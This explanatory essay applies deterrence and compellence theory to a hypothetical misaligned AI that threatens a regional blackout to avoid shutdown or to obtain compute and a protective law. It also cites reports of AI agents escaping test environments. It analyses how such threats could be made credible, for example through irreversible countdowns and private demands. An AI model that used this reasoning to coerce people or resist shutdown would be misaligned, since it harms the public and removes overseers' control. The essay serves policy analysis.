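# Compellence and deterrence when an AI threatens infrastructure

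## Threats, demands and an AI that could damage infrastructure

Coercion means influencing someone's choice by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying. It takes two forms. Deterrence is a threat meant to keep someone from doing something they have not yet done. Compellence is a threat meant to make someone do something, or stop something they are already doing. A state that warns its neighbor not to send troops across the border is practicing deterrence. If the troops have already crossed and the state threatens to bomb them unless they leave, it is practicing compellence. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, because English had no ready counterpart to "deterrence" for the more active kind of threat. Both ideas were developed for armies and nuclear weapons, but their definitions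 don't require the threat to come from a state or a human. An artificial intelligence (AI) system that could damage power, water or communications, and threatened to do so unless people did what it wanted, would also be practicing coercion.

The challenger makes the threat, and the target must answer it. The challenger's demand is deterrent if the target must refrain from something and compellent if the target must do something. Either kind needs an assurance, a stated or implied promise that the harm will not follow if the target complies. Schelling's example is a man with a gun who says "One more step and I shoot." The threat deters only if the listener also believes he won't be shot if he stops, because otherwise he has no reason to stop.

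Coercion, unlike taking something by force, works only if the target decides to comply. Schelling's opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, illustrates this with unarmed combat. A policeman can knock a man out, but then somebody has to carry him to jail. A painful hold that eases as long as the man cooperates can make him walk there himself. Biddle, in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers, stresses that the challenger needs the target's cooperation, however grudging, and can fail to get it even when far stronger.

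### What kind of AI, and why infrastructure

A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers can retrain or switch off a misaligned system that they still supervise, so misalignment alone does not put anyone in danger of blackmail. The danger arises when there is also a loss of control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use this term for situations where human oversight no longer adequately constrains an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. They found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

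Some experts doubt that "rogue" is the right word for anything seen so far. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, quotes Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who said that the agents in several escapes from test environments "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security around them was lax. This dispute matters a good deal for deciding whom to blame, but less to a threatened target, who mainly needs to know which harm depends on which action. It still has some bearing on the target's decision, because a system following a garbled instruction may not stop when people comply, which would make any assurance that it will stop unreliable.

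An AI that threatens infrastructure has leverage only while the infrastructure is unharmed. *The Diplomacy of Violence* says that the power to hurt, unlike force, which succeeds when used, is "most successful when held in reserve." Biddle notes that once a hostage-taker kills the hostage, the other side has no remaining reason to concede. Schelling makes the same point in a footnote about a film in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to learn where the money is. The mate laughs because everyone present knows that a man with a cut throat cannot tell them. An AI that wants computing capacity from a region faces the same problem. If it takes down the grid, the region's data centers cannot supply that capacity, and the people there have no further reason to try.

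Damage can be gradual and reversible. Schelling observes that a landlord who wants a tenant out does better to turn off the water and electricity than to throw him into the street, because the discomfort builds slowly and ends when the tenant leaves. Similarly, an AI that causes a blackout it can end at will can offer to restore power if its demands are met. If it has wrecked the equipment, it can only threaten to do the same elsewhere.

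### The running scenario

Suppose a misaligned AI has gained enough access to a regional power grid to disrupt the supply, and the utility, the government and the AI's developer all believe it could do so. It threatens them with a blackout and makes one of two demands, either "do not shut me down" or "give me this much compute and a law protecting me by Friday." Compute means the chips and data-center capacity used to train and run AI systems. The law would be a form of legal cover, which is any law, contract or official permission that protects the AI or its operation from interference. If nobody has yet begun a shutdown, the first demand is deterrent, while the second is compellent. The AI, the grid and the threatened blackout are the same in both cases, so any difference in how people should respond must come from the demand.

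The scenario is hypothetical. As of early December 2026, no public report describes an AI that threatened infrastructure on its own account and made demands. The real incidents nearest to it each lack some part of it:

- In July 2026 OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup, as Ortutay recounts. They took access without bargaining for it, which in Schelling's terms is force and not coercion.
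- In the same month the security company Sysdig described JadePuffer, an extortion operation in which an AI agent broke into a server, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. A person had nevertheless set up and directed the operation and picked the victim, according to Syzov (2026), in a Ukrainian report whose title translates as *The First Autonomous AI Ransomware Attack Needed Human Control*. The challenger was human.
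- On December 5 the FBI warned that hackers were using autonomous AI tools against governments and critical infrastructure around the world, in campaigns running since at least October. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the tools automate every step from the first scan to the theft of data. Here too people chose the purpose.

A hypothetical in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), comes closer than any of these. They imagine an agent that a mid-sized firm has adapted for commercial cyber operations. Over several weeks it gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems, and begins extracting payments that it presents as consulting fees, while feeding the firm falsified logs. Colgan and colleagues also point out that a capable system could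 block its own shutdown by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people who would order it. Only coercion involves a threat, and unlike deception, it leaves officials aware that they have a choice to make.

Their main finding is that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do so quickly within the law. The demand "do not shut me down" might therefore take less away from the people who receive it, because they could not easily shut the AI down anyway. Even if they cut the electricity, on-site backup power might keep the AI running, as it kept data centers running in two recent events when they lost grid power. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) adds that companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many machines and have no single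 plug.

### An exercise without demands

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise, Robot Insurgency, in which the American research organization RAND presented participants with a crisis of roughly this size. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, between 11 and 14 people played the senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as National Security Advisor. Some of the players had held such posts, and others were serving officials or policy analysts.

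The exercise had two turns. In the first, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and had since spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents had no known motives and did not communicate.

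Participants most wanted to know who was responsible. They saw an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They did not think the United States could prepare for both at once. They asked for ways to shut down only selected systems, backups for critical infrastructure, a quick way to analyze an unfamiliar AI model, and a back channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. In all four runs, they also wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

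The agents in Robot Insurgency destroyed and seized things but made no demands, so participants never had to decide whether to give in. A scenario without demands involves no coercion, even if many people die. As with a flood or an invasion, the sensible response was to find the agents, contain them and restore what they had broken. The only threats were ones that participants wanted to make, to deter China and other states from exploiting the confusion. Participants did say that they needed to better understand a rogue AI's motivations and psychology in order to communicate with it.

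*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that people may be unable to deter a powerful rogue AI, because deterrence needs an adversary that perceives threats, weighs consequences and changes its behavior, and such an AI might not do these things in a way that people could use. The argument may well hold for the agents in the exercise, which made no demands. It is weaker for an AI that offers to spare a grid in return for compute, because that AI has revealed that it wants something people can withhold.

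### When complying is the cheaper choice

Once there is a demand, the target has a decision to make, and its structure is simple enough to write down. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture that he first gave in 1959, set it out as a game in which the victim either resists or complies and the threatener either accepts the answer or punishes. Punishment can follow either answer, so the target needs two probabilities and not one. Five quantities are enough:

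- C is the cost of complying with the demand.
- F is the expected cost of later demands that compliance invites.
- H is the threatened harm.
- p is the probability of that harm if the target refuses.
- r is the probability of that harm even though the target complies.

Refusal has an expected cost of pH. Compliance costs C and F for certain, in the sense that the target takes both on by agreeing, and it leaves a remaining risk of rH. Complying is cheaper when C + F + rH is less than pH. Moving rH to the other side gives the compliance condition: a target complies when

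C + F < (p − r)H

The right-hand side is what the target gains by giving in. It depends on the difference between the two probabilities, so even a terrifying threat is useless to the challenger if the harm is as likely after compliance as after refusal. As far as the participants in Robot Insurgency could tell, p equaled r, so no concession could have reduced the risk. For the same reason, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that a challenger needs credible assurances as well as credible threats.

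F, the term for later demands, is the easiest to forget. Schelling describes a challenger who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" and whose target must wonder whether a demand for a second mile will follow. Later demands may also come from someone else, since giving in can send a signal to others. *Factors of extortion scenarios* adds this complication to the simple two-player case. When an AI asks for compute, there is a further reason to expect a large F, because the added compute may make the AI more capable and so better placed to threaten again.

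An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. An AI demands compute and a protective law by Friday, and threatens a long blackout that would cost the region $10 billion. Providing the compute and living with the law would cost $1 billion, and the government expects later demands to cost another $1.5 billion. It thinks the AI has a 40 percent chance of causing the blackout if refused and a 10 percent chance even if the government complies. Refusing therefore has an expected cost of $4 billion. Complying has an expected cost of $3.5 billion, which is $2.5 billion for the current and later demands plus $1 billion for the remaining blackout risk. The government gives in because complying is slightly cheaper.

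Suppose the government trusts the AI a little less and puts the chance of a blackout despite compliance at 20 percent. Complying then costs $4.5 billion, so the government refuses, although the threat itself has not changed. Or suppose the AI causes a short blackout on Wednesday to prove that it is serious, and the government raises its estimate of p from 40 to 50 percent. An AI that cuts the power before the deadline also looks less likely to keep its word. If r therefore rises from 10 to 30 percent, compliance becomes less attractive, because the right-hand side of the condition falls from $3 billion to $2 billion.

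Real targets would have to guess most of these quantities. They could estimate H from past blackouts with some confidence, but p and r are beliefs about how an unfamiliar system will behave. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that the credibility of assurances depends on the challenger's power and its reputation for restraint, and an AI making its first demand has no such reputation. Expected cost is also a crude measure when lives are at stake, and a government might reasonably concede more than the formula allows to avoid a small chance of catastrophe. The condition is most useful for identifying where people disagree. Two advisers who both fear the blackout may still give opposite advice because one doubts the AI's promise or expects a second demand soon.

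The same inequality applies to the demand "Do not shut me down." C is then the danger of leaving a misaligned AI running, which could be far larger than the price of some chips, or fairly small if the shutdown would probably have failed anyway. F covers whatever the AI might demand later, using the time it gained from compliance.

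## How to tell whether a demand asks people to refrain or to act

The two demands in the scenario are easy to tell apart, but others that a misaligned AI might make are not. "Cancel tonight's shutdown" requires someone to act, but the action keeps things as they are. "Keep my power on" also keeps things as they are, though it may require daily work from hundreds of people. Wording is a poor guide, because almost any demand can be phrased as a prohibition. For example, an AI could demand more chips by saying "do not leave me without another 10,000 chips."

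### Four questions, in order

Most demands can be classified by asking whether doing nothing would satisfy them. Doing nothing here means letting existing arrangements run without making any new decision. If nobody plans to shut the AI down, its operators comply with "do not shut me down" by carrying on as before, so the demand is deterrent. Carrying on as before will not give the AI compute that it lacks, so a demand for compute is compellent. Each demand has to be classified separately, even when a single threat backs several. If an AI uses one threat to demand both that it be left running and that a government pass a new law, the government might accept one demand and refuse the other.

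Another test is who must make the next move. Schelling puts the distinction largely in timing and initiative, and he explains it with two cars. A driver who parks across a road can wait, because the other driver must decide whether to crash. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way has a harder job, because he must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop. An AI that forbids its own shutdown is like the parked driver, since it needs to act only if the operators try to shut it down. If it demands compute and the operators do nothing, it must either cause the blackout or let its threat lapse.

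A deadline for action is good evidence of compellence, but the lack of one proves little. Schelling thought that compellence must have a deadline, because otherwise "tomorrow never comes", whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. Sechser (2011) disagrees. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, a dataset of 210 episodes between states, he observes that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, since leaders like to keep their options open in a crisis. A date can also mark the end of a demand to refrain, as in "Do not shut me down before Friday", which tells the operators when they will be free to act.

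A final question is whether compliance would change the material status quo, which is the actual state of affairs when the threat is made, regardless of who is in the right. For an AI, that includes which machines it runs on, who controls them and which laws protect it. This question is a useful check on the first, because people who disagree about the AI's rights can still agree on whether a server is running.

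### Stopping something already under way

Schelling mentions a scheme by the political scientist J. David Singer, who asked both what the challenger wants the target to do and what the target is doing already. Combining the two gives four possibilities:

- The target is holding back and must go on holding back ("do not shut me down").
- The target is holding back and must act ("give me compute").
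- The target is acting and must stop ("halt the shutdown").
- The target is acting and must continue ("keep supplying my power").

The demands to stop and to continue take more thought.

A threat to make someone stop has, in Schelling's words, "some of the character of a compellent threat". The target must change its behavior, which raises the question of when, and the challenger may have to start hurting it instead of waiting. But such a demand can be clearer than most compellent demands, because if the activity is distinct, the target knows it must give up all of it. Schelling's examples are spy-plane flights and fishing inside a twelve-mile limit. He contrasts them with support for an insurgency, which is complex, ill defined and hard to observe. An AI's demand to "halt the shutdown" resembles the spy-flight case, while "stop interfering with me" is more like the insurgency case because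 it could cover monitoring, retraining, limits on network access or even an ordinary security patch.

Some later accounts don't treat a demand to stop an ongoing action as an intermediate case. *Outline of Lecture 8*, a set of university teaching notes, lists persuading an opponent to stop or change an action under compellence. That works for a quick classification, but stopping an action is a smaller concession than undoing it. Levy (2008), in *Deterrence and Coercive Diplomacy*, reviews the work of the political scientist Alexander George, who argued that it is harder to persuade someone to undo what they have done than to stop what they are doing. Engineers who are shutting down an AI can meet a demand to halt by leaving the remaining machines on, but to meet a demand to switch it back on, they must also restart the others.

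A demand to continue is easy to overlook because it sounds like a request for help. Holsti (1964), following Singer, points out in *The Concept of Power in the Study of International Relations* that influence includes getting others to keep up a policy that already suits you. If a utility already supplies the AI's data center, "keep supplying my power" is a deterrent demand because it requires no new decision and the threat applies only if the utility stops. Complying still takes more than holding back, because the utility has to keep paying and working. The demand can also grow into one for more compute if "maintenance" comes to mean replacing old chips with faster ones.

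### Counting only material change

Sechser needed a rule for classifying crises consistently without judging who was in the right. His dataset includes a threat only if one state explicitly demands that another materially change the status quo, and backs the demand with military force. A demand to reverse a policy does not count if the policy has not yet taken effect or has almost no material effect.

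This rule excludes a well-known warning from the Korean War. In 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Some scholars regard the warning as compellent because Washington had already approved the crossing and would have had to reverse that decision to comply. Sechser leaves it out because no American forces had entered North Korea yet.

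The rule also excludes most threats by a state that has already taken what it wants. In 1996 Greece and Turkey took turns planting their flags on a disputed island (Imia in Greece, Kardak in Turkey), and each warned the other to drop its claim. Each planting was a fait accompli, a seizure that leaves the other side to accept the loss or fight to reverse it. Sechser argues that a threat made after such a seizure is typically deterrent, since the loser can comply by doing nothing. He takes the same view of threats meant to make a state recognize a breakaway territory's independence.

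The main advantage of this approach is that neither side can change the label by claiming a right. For example, an AI cannot turn a demand for new chips into deterrence by insisting it deserves them. The approach also doesn't require anyone to judge whether the challenger is sincere. Sechser kept even threats that later looked like bluffs, because the target often could not have recognized them as bluffs at the time, and people facing an unfamiliar AI would have the same difficulty.

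A rule based on material change also has drawbacks. If an official has ordered a shutdown but every server is still running, the rule ignores the step the official must take to call it off. And it treats stolen property as part of the status quo once the theft is complete. Sechser says explicitly that he isn't judging rightful ownership, but victims may still think he is when the thief's threat is called a "deterrent".

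His cases also have a narrower scope than his rule, because they include only threats between states that were not already at war. An AI's threat would not qualify, and a demand made during a blackout would more closely resemble the wartime threats he left out. The material test still works for an AI, but any comparison with the historical cases is an analogy.

### When the two sides start from different baselines

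Sechser adopted the material test partly because of a dispute over an earlier set of cases. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had collected 58 crises in which one state tried to protect another from a threatened attack, and judged that deterrence had succeeded in 34. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reexamined these cases and accepted only ten as genuine attempts at deterrence, of which at most two had succeeded. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, gives these figures and notes that the two pairs of researchers had agreed on the definition.

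Lebow and Stein (1990), in *Deterrence*, objected in part that some of the cases were really compellence. The best-known example is American threats against China over Taiwan in the 1950s. Washington saw these threats as deterrent because it was telling China not to attack, but Lebow and Stein argued, in a passage that Sechser quotes, that Beijing saw them as a means of "forcing Beijing to accept an otherwise unnatural division of its country". They made a similar argument about Panama in 1903, when the United States threatened to resist a Colombian invasion. Colombia only had to refrain from invading, but it would then lose a province that had just revolted.

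Some of the disputed cases do not depend on whose view one takes. Lebow and Stein also reclassified a British threat that made Turkish troops leave Taba in 1906, and American and Israeli pressure on Syria to halt its attack on Jordan in 1970. Both demands required the target to stop or reverse something it was already doing.

Huth and Russett (1990), in *Testing Deterrence Theory*, rejected the charge that they had confused deterrence with compellence. They said several of the disputed cases, including Britain's confrontation with Turkey in 1922, contained both. This is plausible because a state can tell an opponent both to withdraw and to advance no further. An AI could likewise say "halt the shutdown and never try again", which is a compellent demand followed by a deterrent one.

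Huth and Russett also used "attacker" to mean only the state that made the first military move or verbal threat in a particular sequence of events. That avoids a moral judgment, but someone must still decide where the sequence begins. People who order a shutdown are responding to an attack if the sequence begins when the AI broke into the grid, but they made the first move if it begins with their order. Huth also applied a cutoff, dropping some cases because the defender made its threat only after 200 to 250 people had died, by which point the threat was compellent. A similar cutoff for a shutdown might be the moment the first server is turned off. Any such cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but people can agree on it in advance.

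The argument over baselines explains only part of the gap between 34 successes and two. According to Fearon, Lebow and Stein rejected most of the cases because they saw too little evidence that the attacker, the defender or both seriously intended to fight. By that standard, an AI that forbade a shutdown nobody was considering would not have deterred anyone.

Scholars have classified the moves in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in different ways. The United States first warned the Soviet Union not to put offensive weapons in Cuba, a deterrent threat that failed. An earlier dataset by the political scientist Walter Petersen listed the Soviet installation of missiles as a compellent threat. Sechser calls that misleading, because Moscow had threatened nobody and hoped to finish the sites before Washington noticed. Lebow and Stein add that, from the Soviet side, the missiles were partly meant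 to deter an American invasion. The American demand to remove them was compellent under any of these approaches, although Schelling notes that the naval blockade had some of the static quality of deterrence, because the ships could wait for the Soviets to decide.

Asking how each side sees the baseline helps predict how hard the target will resist. Levy explains that people judge gains and losses from a reference point, which may differ from the status quo. A state that has just lost territory usually doesn't adjust its reference point at once, so a warning not to retake the land feels like a further loss. But if the label depends on each side's baseline, one threat can have two correct labels, and each side has a reason to claim the baseline that suits it. It seems best to classify the demand by what compliance would require, and to record separately what the target believes it would be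 giving up.

### Ten demands classified

The table applies the four questions to ten demands, each backed by the threat of a blackout.

| Demand | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do not shut me down | Deterrent, if nobody has begun | The operators comply by leaving the AI running, and no deadline applies. |
| Cancel the shutdown set for tonight | Close to compellent | Someone must withdraw the order or stop the timer by tonight, although the machines are still on. |
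| Halt the shutdown in progress | Compellent | Engineers must break off something they have started. |
| Switch me back on | Compellent | People must restart the machines. If the AI is fully off, another copy or an earlier message must carry the threat. |
| Do not retrain me | Deterrent, if no retraining has begun | The developer leaves the model as it is. If retraining is already running, the developer must stop it. |
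| Do not inspect or repair the threatened systems | Deterrent for new work, compellent for work under way | The utility can refrain from sending crews, but it must call back any already there. |
| Leave my unauthorized copies alone | Deterrent, after a fait accompli | The copies are already running, so nobody has to act. The owners of the machines may still see a loss. |
| Grant me compute | Compellent | People must provide capacity that the AI does not have. |
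| Pass a law protecting me | Compellent | A legislature must act. |
| Keep supplying power and maintenance | Deterrent | People continue what they already do. New or better equipment would make the demand compellent. |

Sechser's rule gives a different answer for the shutdown set for tonight. Like the American crossing into North Korea, the shutdown is a decision that has not yet had any material effect, so he would not count the demand as compellent. The law could be another exception if it only confirmed a protection the AI already had in practice. It would then change almost nothing material, though legislators would still have to vote for it. Officials deciding what to do should give more weight to the action they would have to take. Anyone comparing the demand with Sechser's historical cases, including their success rates, should use his rule, because he used it to select the cases.

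A demand classed as deterrent can still be harmful to accept. "Do not inspect or repair the threatened systems" may require no action, but obeying it would stop the utility from removing the AI's access to the grid. In the compliance condition, that raises C, the loss from complying, and probably F as well, because the AI could use the same access to back its next demand.

### Shutdown

A demand not to be shut down is the hardest to classify because it can change within hours from asking people to refrain to asking them to act, even if the wording stays the same. Suppose an AI repeats "do not shut me down" every day. On Monday nobody is considering a shutdown, and the demand is deterrent. On Tuesday officials discuss one but decide nothing, so they can still comply by doing nothing. On Wednesday afternoon the government orders a shutdown for midnight, and complying now requires it to cancel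 the order.

On Wednesday afternoon every machine is still running. Nothing has materially changed, so under Sechser's rule the demand is still not compellent. But the government can no longer comply by doing nothing. If a timer controls the shutdown, someone must stop the timer. If an engineer has to throw a switch at midnight, she could comply by not throwing it, but she would be disobeying an order unless her superiors withdrew it. The demand therefore comes close to compellence once the order exists. After the first machines go off, the government would have to halt a shutdown in progress, and by Thursday morning, with everything off, it would have to reverse the shutdown.

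The timing of the threat therefore matters as much as its wording. If the AI threatened a blackout on Monday and the government ordered the shutdown anyway, its deterrent threat failed. If it threatens again on Wednesday evening, it is making a new threat that demands action rather than restraint, much as Washington had to do once the missiles were in Cuba. Sechser similarly counts as separate episodes the new threats of force that Britain and France attached to each of their successive demands on Germany for reparations after the First World War.

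Even on Monday, the AI's owners may not accept that they are only being asked to leave things alone. They could regard running the AI as a permission they can withdraw at any time. Someone who lends a car to a neighbor might be told, "Don't ask for it back, or I'll burn down your garage." If the lender complies, the car stays where it is, but it is no longer a loan because the lender can't ask for it back. Similarly, owners who complied would lose the power to shut the AI down, and because a deterrent demand usually has no end date, they might never regain it.

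The owners' baseline is an AI that runs only while they allow it. For others, the baseline may be an AI that is already running. A hospital that relies on the system every day could well see the shutdown as the disruptive change and the AI's demand as a request to leave things alone. If Levy is right about reference points, the owners would probably resist the demand more strongly than its deterrent form implies, particularly if they lost control of the AI only recently. Under the material test, Monday's demand is still deterrent, because the machines are on and can stay on without any new decision. If the permission lapsed unless someone renewed it, the demand would be compellent, because the AI would have to demand the renewal.

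## Why it is harder to make a threat that forces action

Schelling gives several reasons why a compellent threat, which demands action, is less likely to work than a deterrent threat, which demands restraint. Some make the threat less believable, which lowers p, the chance of harm if the target refuses. Others raise r, the chance of harm even if the target complies. Either way, the target gains less by giving in. In UC San Diego's lecture notes *Deterrence and Compellence*, a challenger deters by making the status quo good and issuing a threat, and compels by making the status quo bad and issuing a promise.

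### Starting the harm and keeping it up

A challenger that wants to force action has to move first, like the driver in Schelling's example who wants a parked car out of his way. If an AI demands compute by Friday and officials refuse, it must start an unprovoked blackout to carry out its threat, and officials may doubt that it will. The AI is still running after the refusal, so it has something to lose. A blackout could reveal how it gets into the grid, interrupt its own power supply and end any hesitation about hunting it down. An AI whose servers are already being shut down has less to lose, so p, the probability that it carries out its threat, should usually be higher when the demand is not to be shut down. The difference may be small, though, because revenge gains an AI nothing once it is off.

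A challenger can make a compellent threat believable by starting to carry it out. Biddle explains that deterrence punishes the target *if* it acts, while compellence usually punishes it *until* it acts. This limits how much harm a challenger can plausibly threaten. A deterrent threat can be far out of proportion to what it protects, because the harm never happens if the threat works. But Schelling says that if a man threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves, people won't believe him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done.

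A blackout that wrecks a region's equipment is a bomb of this kind. A threat of hour-long daily outages is easier to believe, because the AI can start them and keep them going, but its H is much smaller. The AI must be able to tolerate the outages for as long as the pressure takes to work, and each one gives engineers more evidence about its access. Compliance also cannot undo past outages, so only future harm counts in people's decision. Schelling warns that a long campaign may leave the opponent with nothing left to lose.

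### Time, a clear task and a reason to trust

A compellent threat needs a deadline that gives the target enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. Schelling notes that it would be useless to threaten to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Soviets are out by next month. In the scenario, a company might give the AI access to existing servers within hours, but new data centers take far longer to build, and a legislature may need weeks to pass a law.

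A tight deadline raises r, because the target may try to comply and fail. In the earlier example of a $10 billion blackout, C and F came to $2.5 billion, and complying lowered the chance of a blackout from 40 to 10 percent. Suppose the government now thinks it has only a 70 percent chance of meeting the deadline, and expects the AI to treat lateness as refusal. Then r rises to 19 percent (70 percent of 10, plus 30 percent of 40). The benefit of trying to comply falls from $3 billion to $2.1 billion, which is less than the $2.5 billion total of C and F, so the government refuses. The AI could extend the deadline, but p would fall because officials would have seen a deadline pass without a blackout.

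Some demands also take a long time to fulfill. For these, Schelling says, the challenger needs a pledge, a hostage or a threat that it can resume. He cites British air campaigns against Arab villages, in which the terms included handing over hostages, apparently so that the British could enforce the other terms without more bombing. A law protecting an AI lasts only until legislators repeal it, so the AI would want to keep its ability to threaten the grid after the vote. That would help it enforce the bargain, but people would still face the threat that the law was meant to end.

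A demand to "do something" also leaves open how much. Schelling contrasts the simple "Leave me alone" with the open-ended "Cooperate". In a deterrent threat, the preparations often show what the challenger forbids, as a trip-wire marks the ground nobody may cross. A compellent threat usually indicates only the general direction of the action demanded. An AI can reduce this problem by naming a number of chips, but "a law protecting me" is much vaguer. Legislators might pass a law that lets courts order a shutdown in an emergency, and the AI might decide that this doesn't count. The legislators' uncertainty about what will satisfy the AI raises r.

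The problem is worse when the challenger demands a result instead of a specific action. Schelling's examples include a father who demands better school grades and an extortionist who wants money and does not care how the victim gets it. The target may try and fail, or succeed without trying. "Make sure nobody interferes with me" is a demand of this kind, and no single official could guarantee it. The challenger may also not know exactly what it wants. Schelling thought this might have been true of the United States when it bombed North Vietnam to reduce the North's support for insurgents in the South. He added that starting such a campaign creates opportunities to change its aims midway.

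A deterrent threat includes a promise not to attack if the target holds back. That promise is easier to believe than one attached to a demand because operators see the AI keep it each day they leave it running and the power stays on. If the AI demands compute and promises to stop after receiving it, operators can't test that promise until they have handed the compute over.

Finally, a government's decisions depend on many people, so changing one official's mind may achieve nothing if someone else has the authority. Schelling notes that Japan's surrender in 1945 depended partly on shifts of influence within its government. In the scenario, the region's residents would suffer the blackout, the developer or a cloud company would control the compute, and legislators would have to pass the law. Even if most of them wanted to give in, they might not manage it by Friday, which again raises r. For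 a deterrent demand, this slowness helps the challenger, because a government that cannot agree on whether to shut the AI down leaves it running, as the AI demanded.

### Complying in public

A compellent demand can also increase C, because complying looks like submission. Schelling points out that China never had to admit that American threats kept it from attacking Taiwan, but the Soviets could not claim that they had been about to remove their missiles from Cuba anyway. If the United States had left its naval base at Guantanamo when Fidel Castro turned off the water, everyone would have seen it as a retreat, but it might have left without embarrassment if an earthquake had dried up the supply. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, observes that backing down is almost always public, whereas an adversary's inaction is hard to interpret.

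Giving in is harder to disguise when a threat demands action. A utility that leaves an AI running can say it never planned a shutdown, but legislators who protect the AI two days after it threatens a blackout will convince few people that they had always intended to. A demand for compute falls somewhere in between, because a company could present the transfer as an ordinary contract. Pressure can also make it harder to take the step it is meant to encourage. Schelling thought that bombing North Vietnam might make its leaders more eager to reduce their support for the insurgents, but would also make doing so more humiliating.

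A challenger can make complying less embarrassing by keeping its demand private or somewhat vague. Schelling suggests that vague demands can be easier to accept, though they are harder to understand; critics complained in 1965 that President Lyndon Johnson had not made clear what North Vietnam had to do. An AI might get further with a private message to one executive than with a public ultimatum. This is concerning because the executive could comply without much embarrassment while other people suffered most of the consequences.

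### An ideal threat and three weaker kinds

Schelling's ideal compellent action does little harm if the target complies and great harm if it does not, and it leaves enough time to comply. Once the action has begun, the challenger cannot stop it, but compliance stops it automatically, and the target understands all this. In the compliance condition, p is then close to 1 and r close to 0. It doesn't matter which side fears the harm more, because only the target can prevent it. Meeting the demand must still be less bad for the target than suffering the harm.

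He found few international examples. An armed convoy on the road to Berlin could come close to the ideal, because it could physically turn back but might not be able to without an intolerable loss of face. Three other kinds of action fall short of the ideal, and the table gives an example of each from the scenario.

| What stops the harm | Problem for the challenger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, automatically, and nothing else (the ideal) | Hard to arrange and to prove | A countdown that the AI cannot cancel and that ends when it receives compute |
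| Compliance, or a change of mind by the challenger | The target may wait for the challenger to back down, so p is lower | A countdown that the AI can also cancel |
| Compliance, but only if the challenger then keeps its word | The challenger may add demands, so r is higher | A blackout that the AI cannot end before it gets compute and may prolong afterward |
| The challenger, at any time, with or without compliance | The target doubts both the threat and the promise | Outages that the AI turns on and off as it likes |

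An AI with control over a region's power would usually be making the weakest of these threats. Delivering chips or passing a law doesn't physically keep the lights on, so the AI could relent without getting them or carry on after it had them. It might try to strengthen the threat with a countdown that it could not cancel. But officials would have to believe that the countdown was real, that the AI could not stop it, and that compliance would stop it. To prove this, the AI would have to reveal how the mechanism worked, which would help engineers disable it. The countdown program could perhaps detect that new servers had come online, but it could hardly judge whether a law was protective enough.

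An AI can more easily use an automatic threat to back the demand "Do not shut me down" than a demand that people take some action. If a blackout begins only when the AI is shut down, people can prevent it by leaving the AI on. For the threat to work, they must believe that the mechanism exists, but they don't need to believe that it can detect whether they have complied.

These kinds of action differ in how closely the harm is connected to the demand. Schelling argues that a close connection makes the demand clearer and shows its limits. Suppose the Soviets wanted Pan American to stop flying to Berlin. They could harass its planes in the Berlin air corridor, or harass them over the Pacific and announce that this would end when the Berlin flights did. Harassment over the Pacific would leave the airline wondering what other favors the Soviets might want before they stopped.

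If an AI wants more of a region's electricity for its data center and disrupts the rest of the supply, people can see what it wants and roughly when it would have enough. If it cuts off a city's water to get a law passed, people can connect the harm to the demand only because the AI has stated it, and it could use the same outage next week to demand something else.

### Cuba in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States got around some of these difficulties. Its warning not to put offensive weapons in Cuba had failed, and Schelling thought this was perhaps because part of it was unclear or hard to believe. Once the missiles were on the island, the Soviets could wait, while President John F. Kennedy had to make the next move and now needed them to act. He could not rely on another verbal warning, and any attack on the well-defended island would have been abrupt and dangerous.

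Kennedy chose a naval blockade of Cuba, which his government called a quarantine. The blockade could not remove the missiles already there, but Soviet cargo ships were on their way, and Moscow had about 48 hours to decide whether they would turn back or meet the US Navy. The Navy could wait for the Soviets to decide, which gave a compellent demand one of the main advantages of a deterrent one. The demand was also unusually clear. Washington knew what it wanted removed, the Soviets could remove it, and the Americans had a fair idea of how long removal would take and how to check it.

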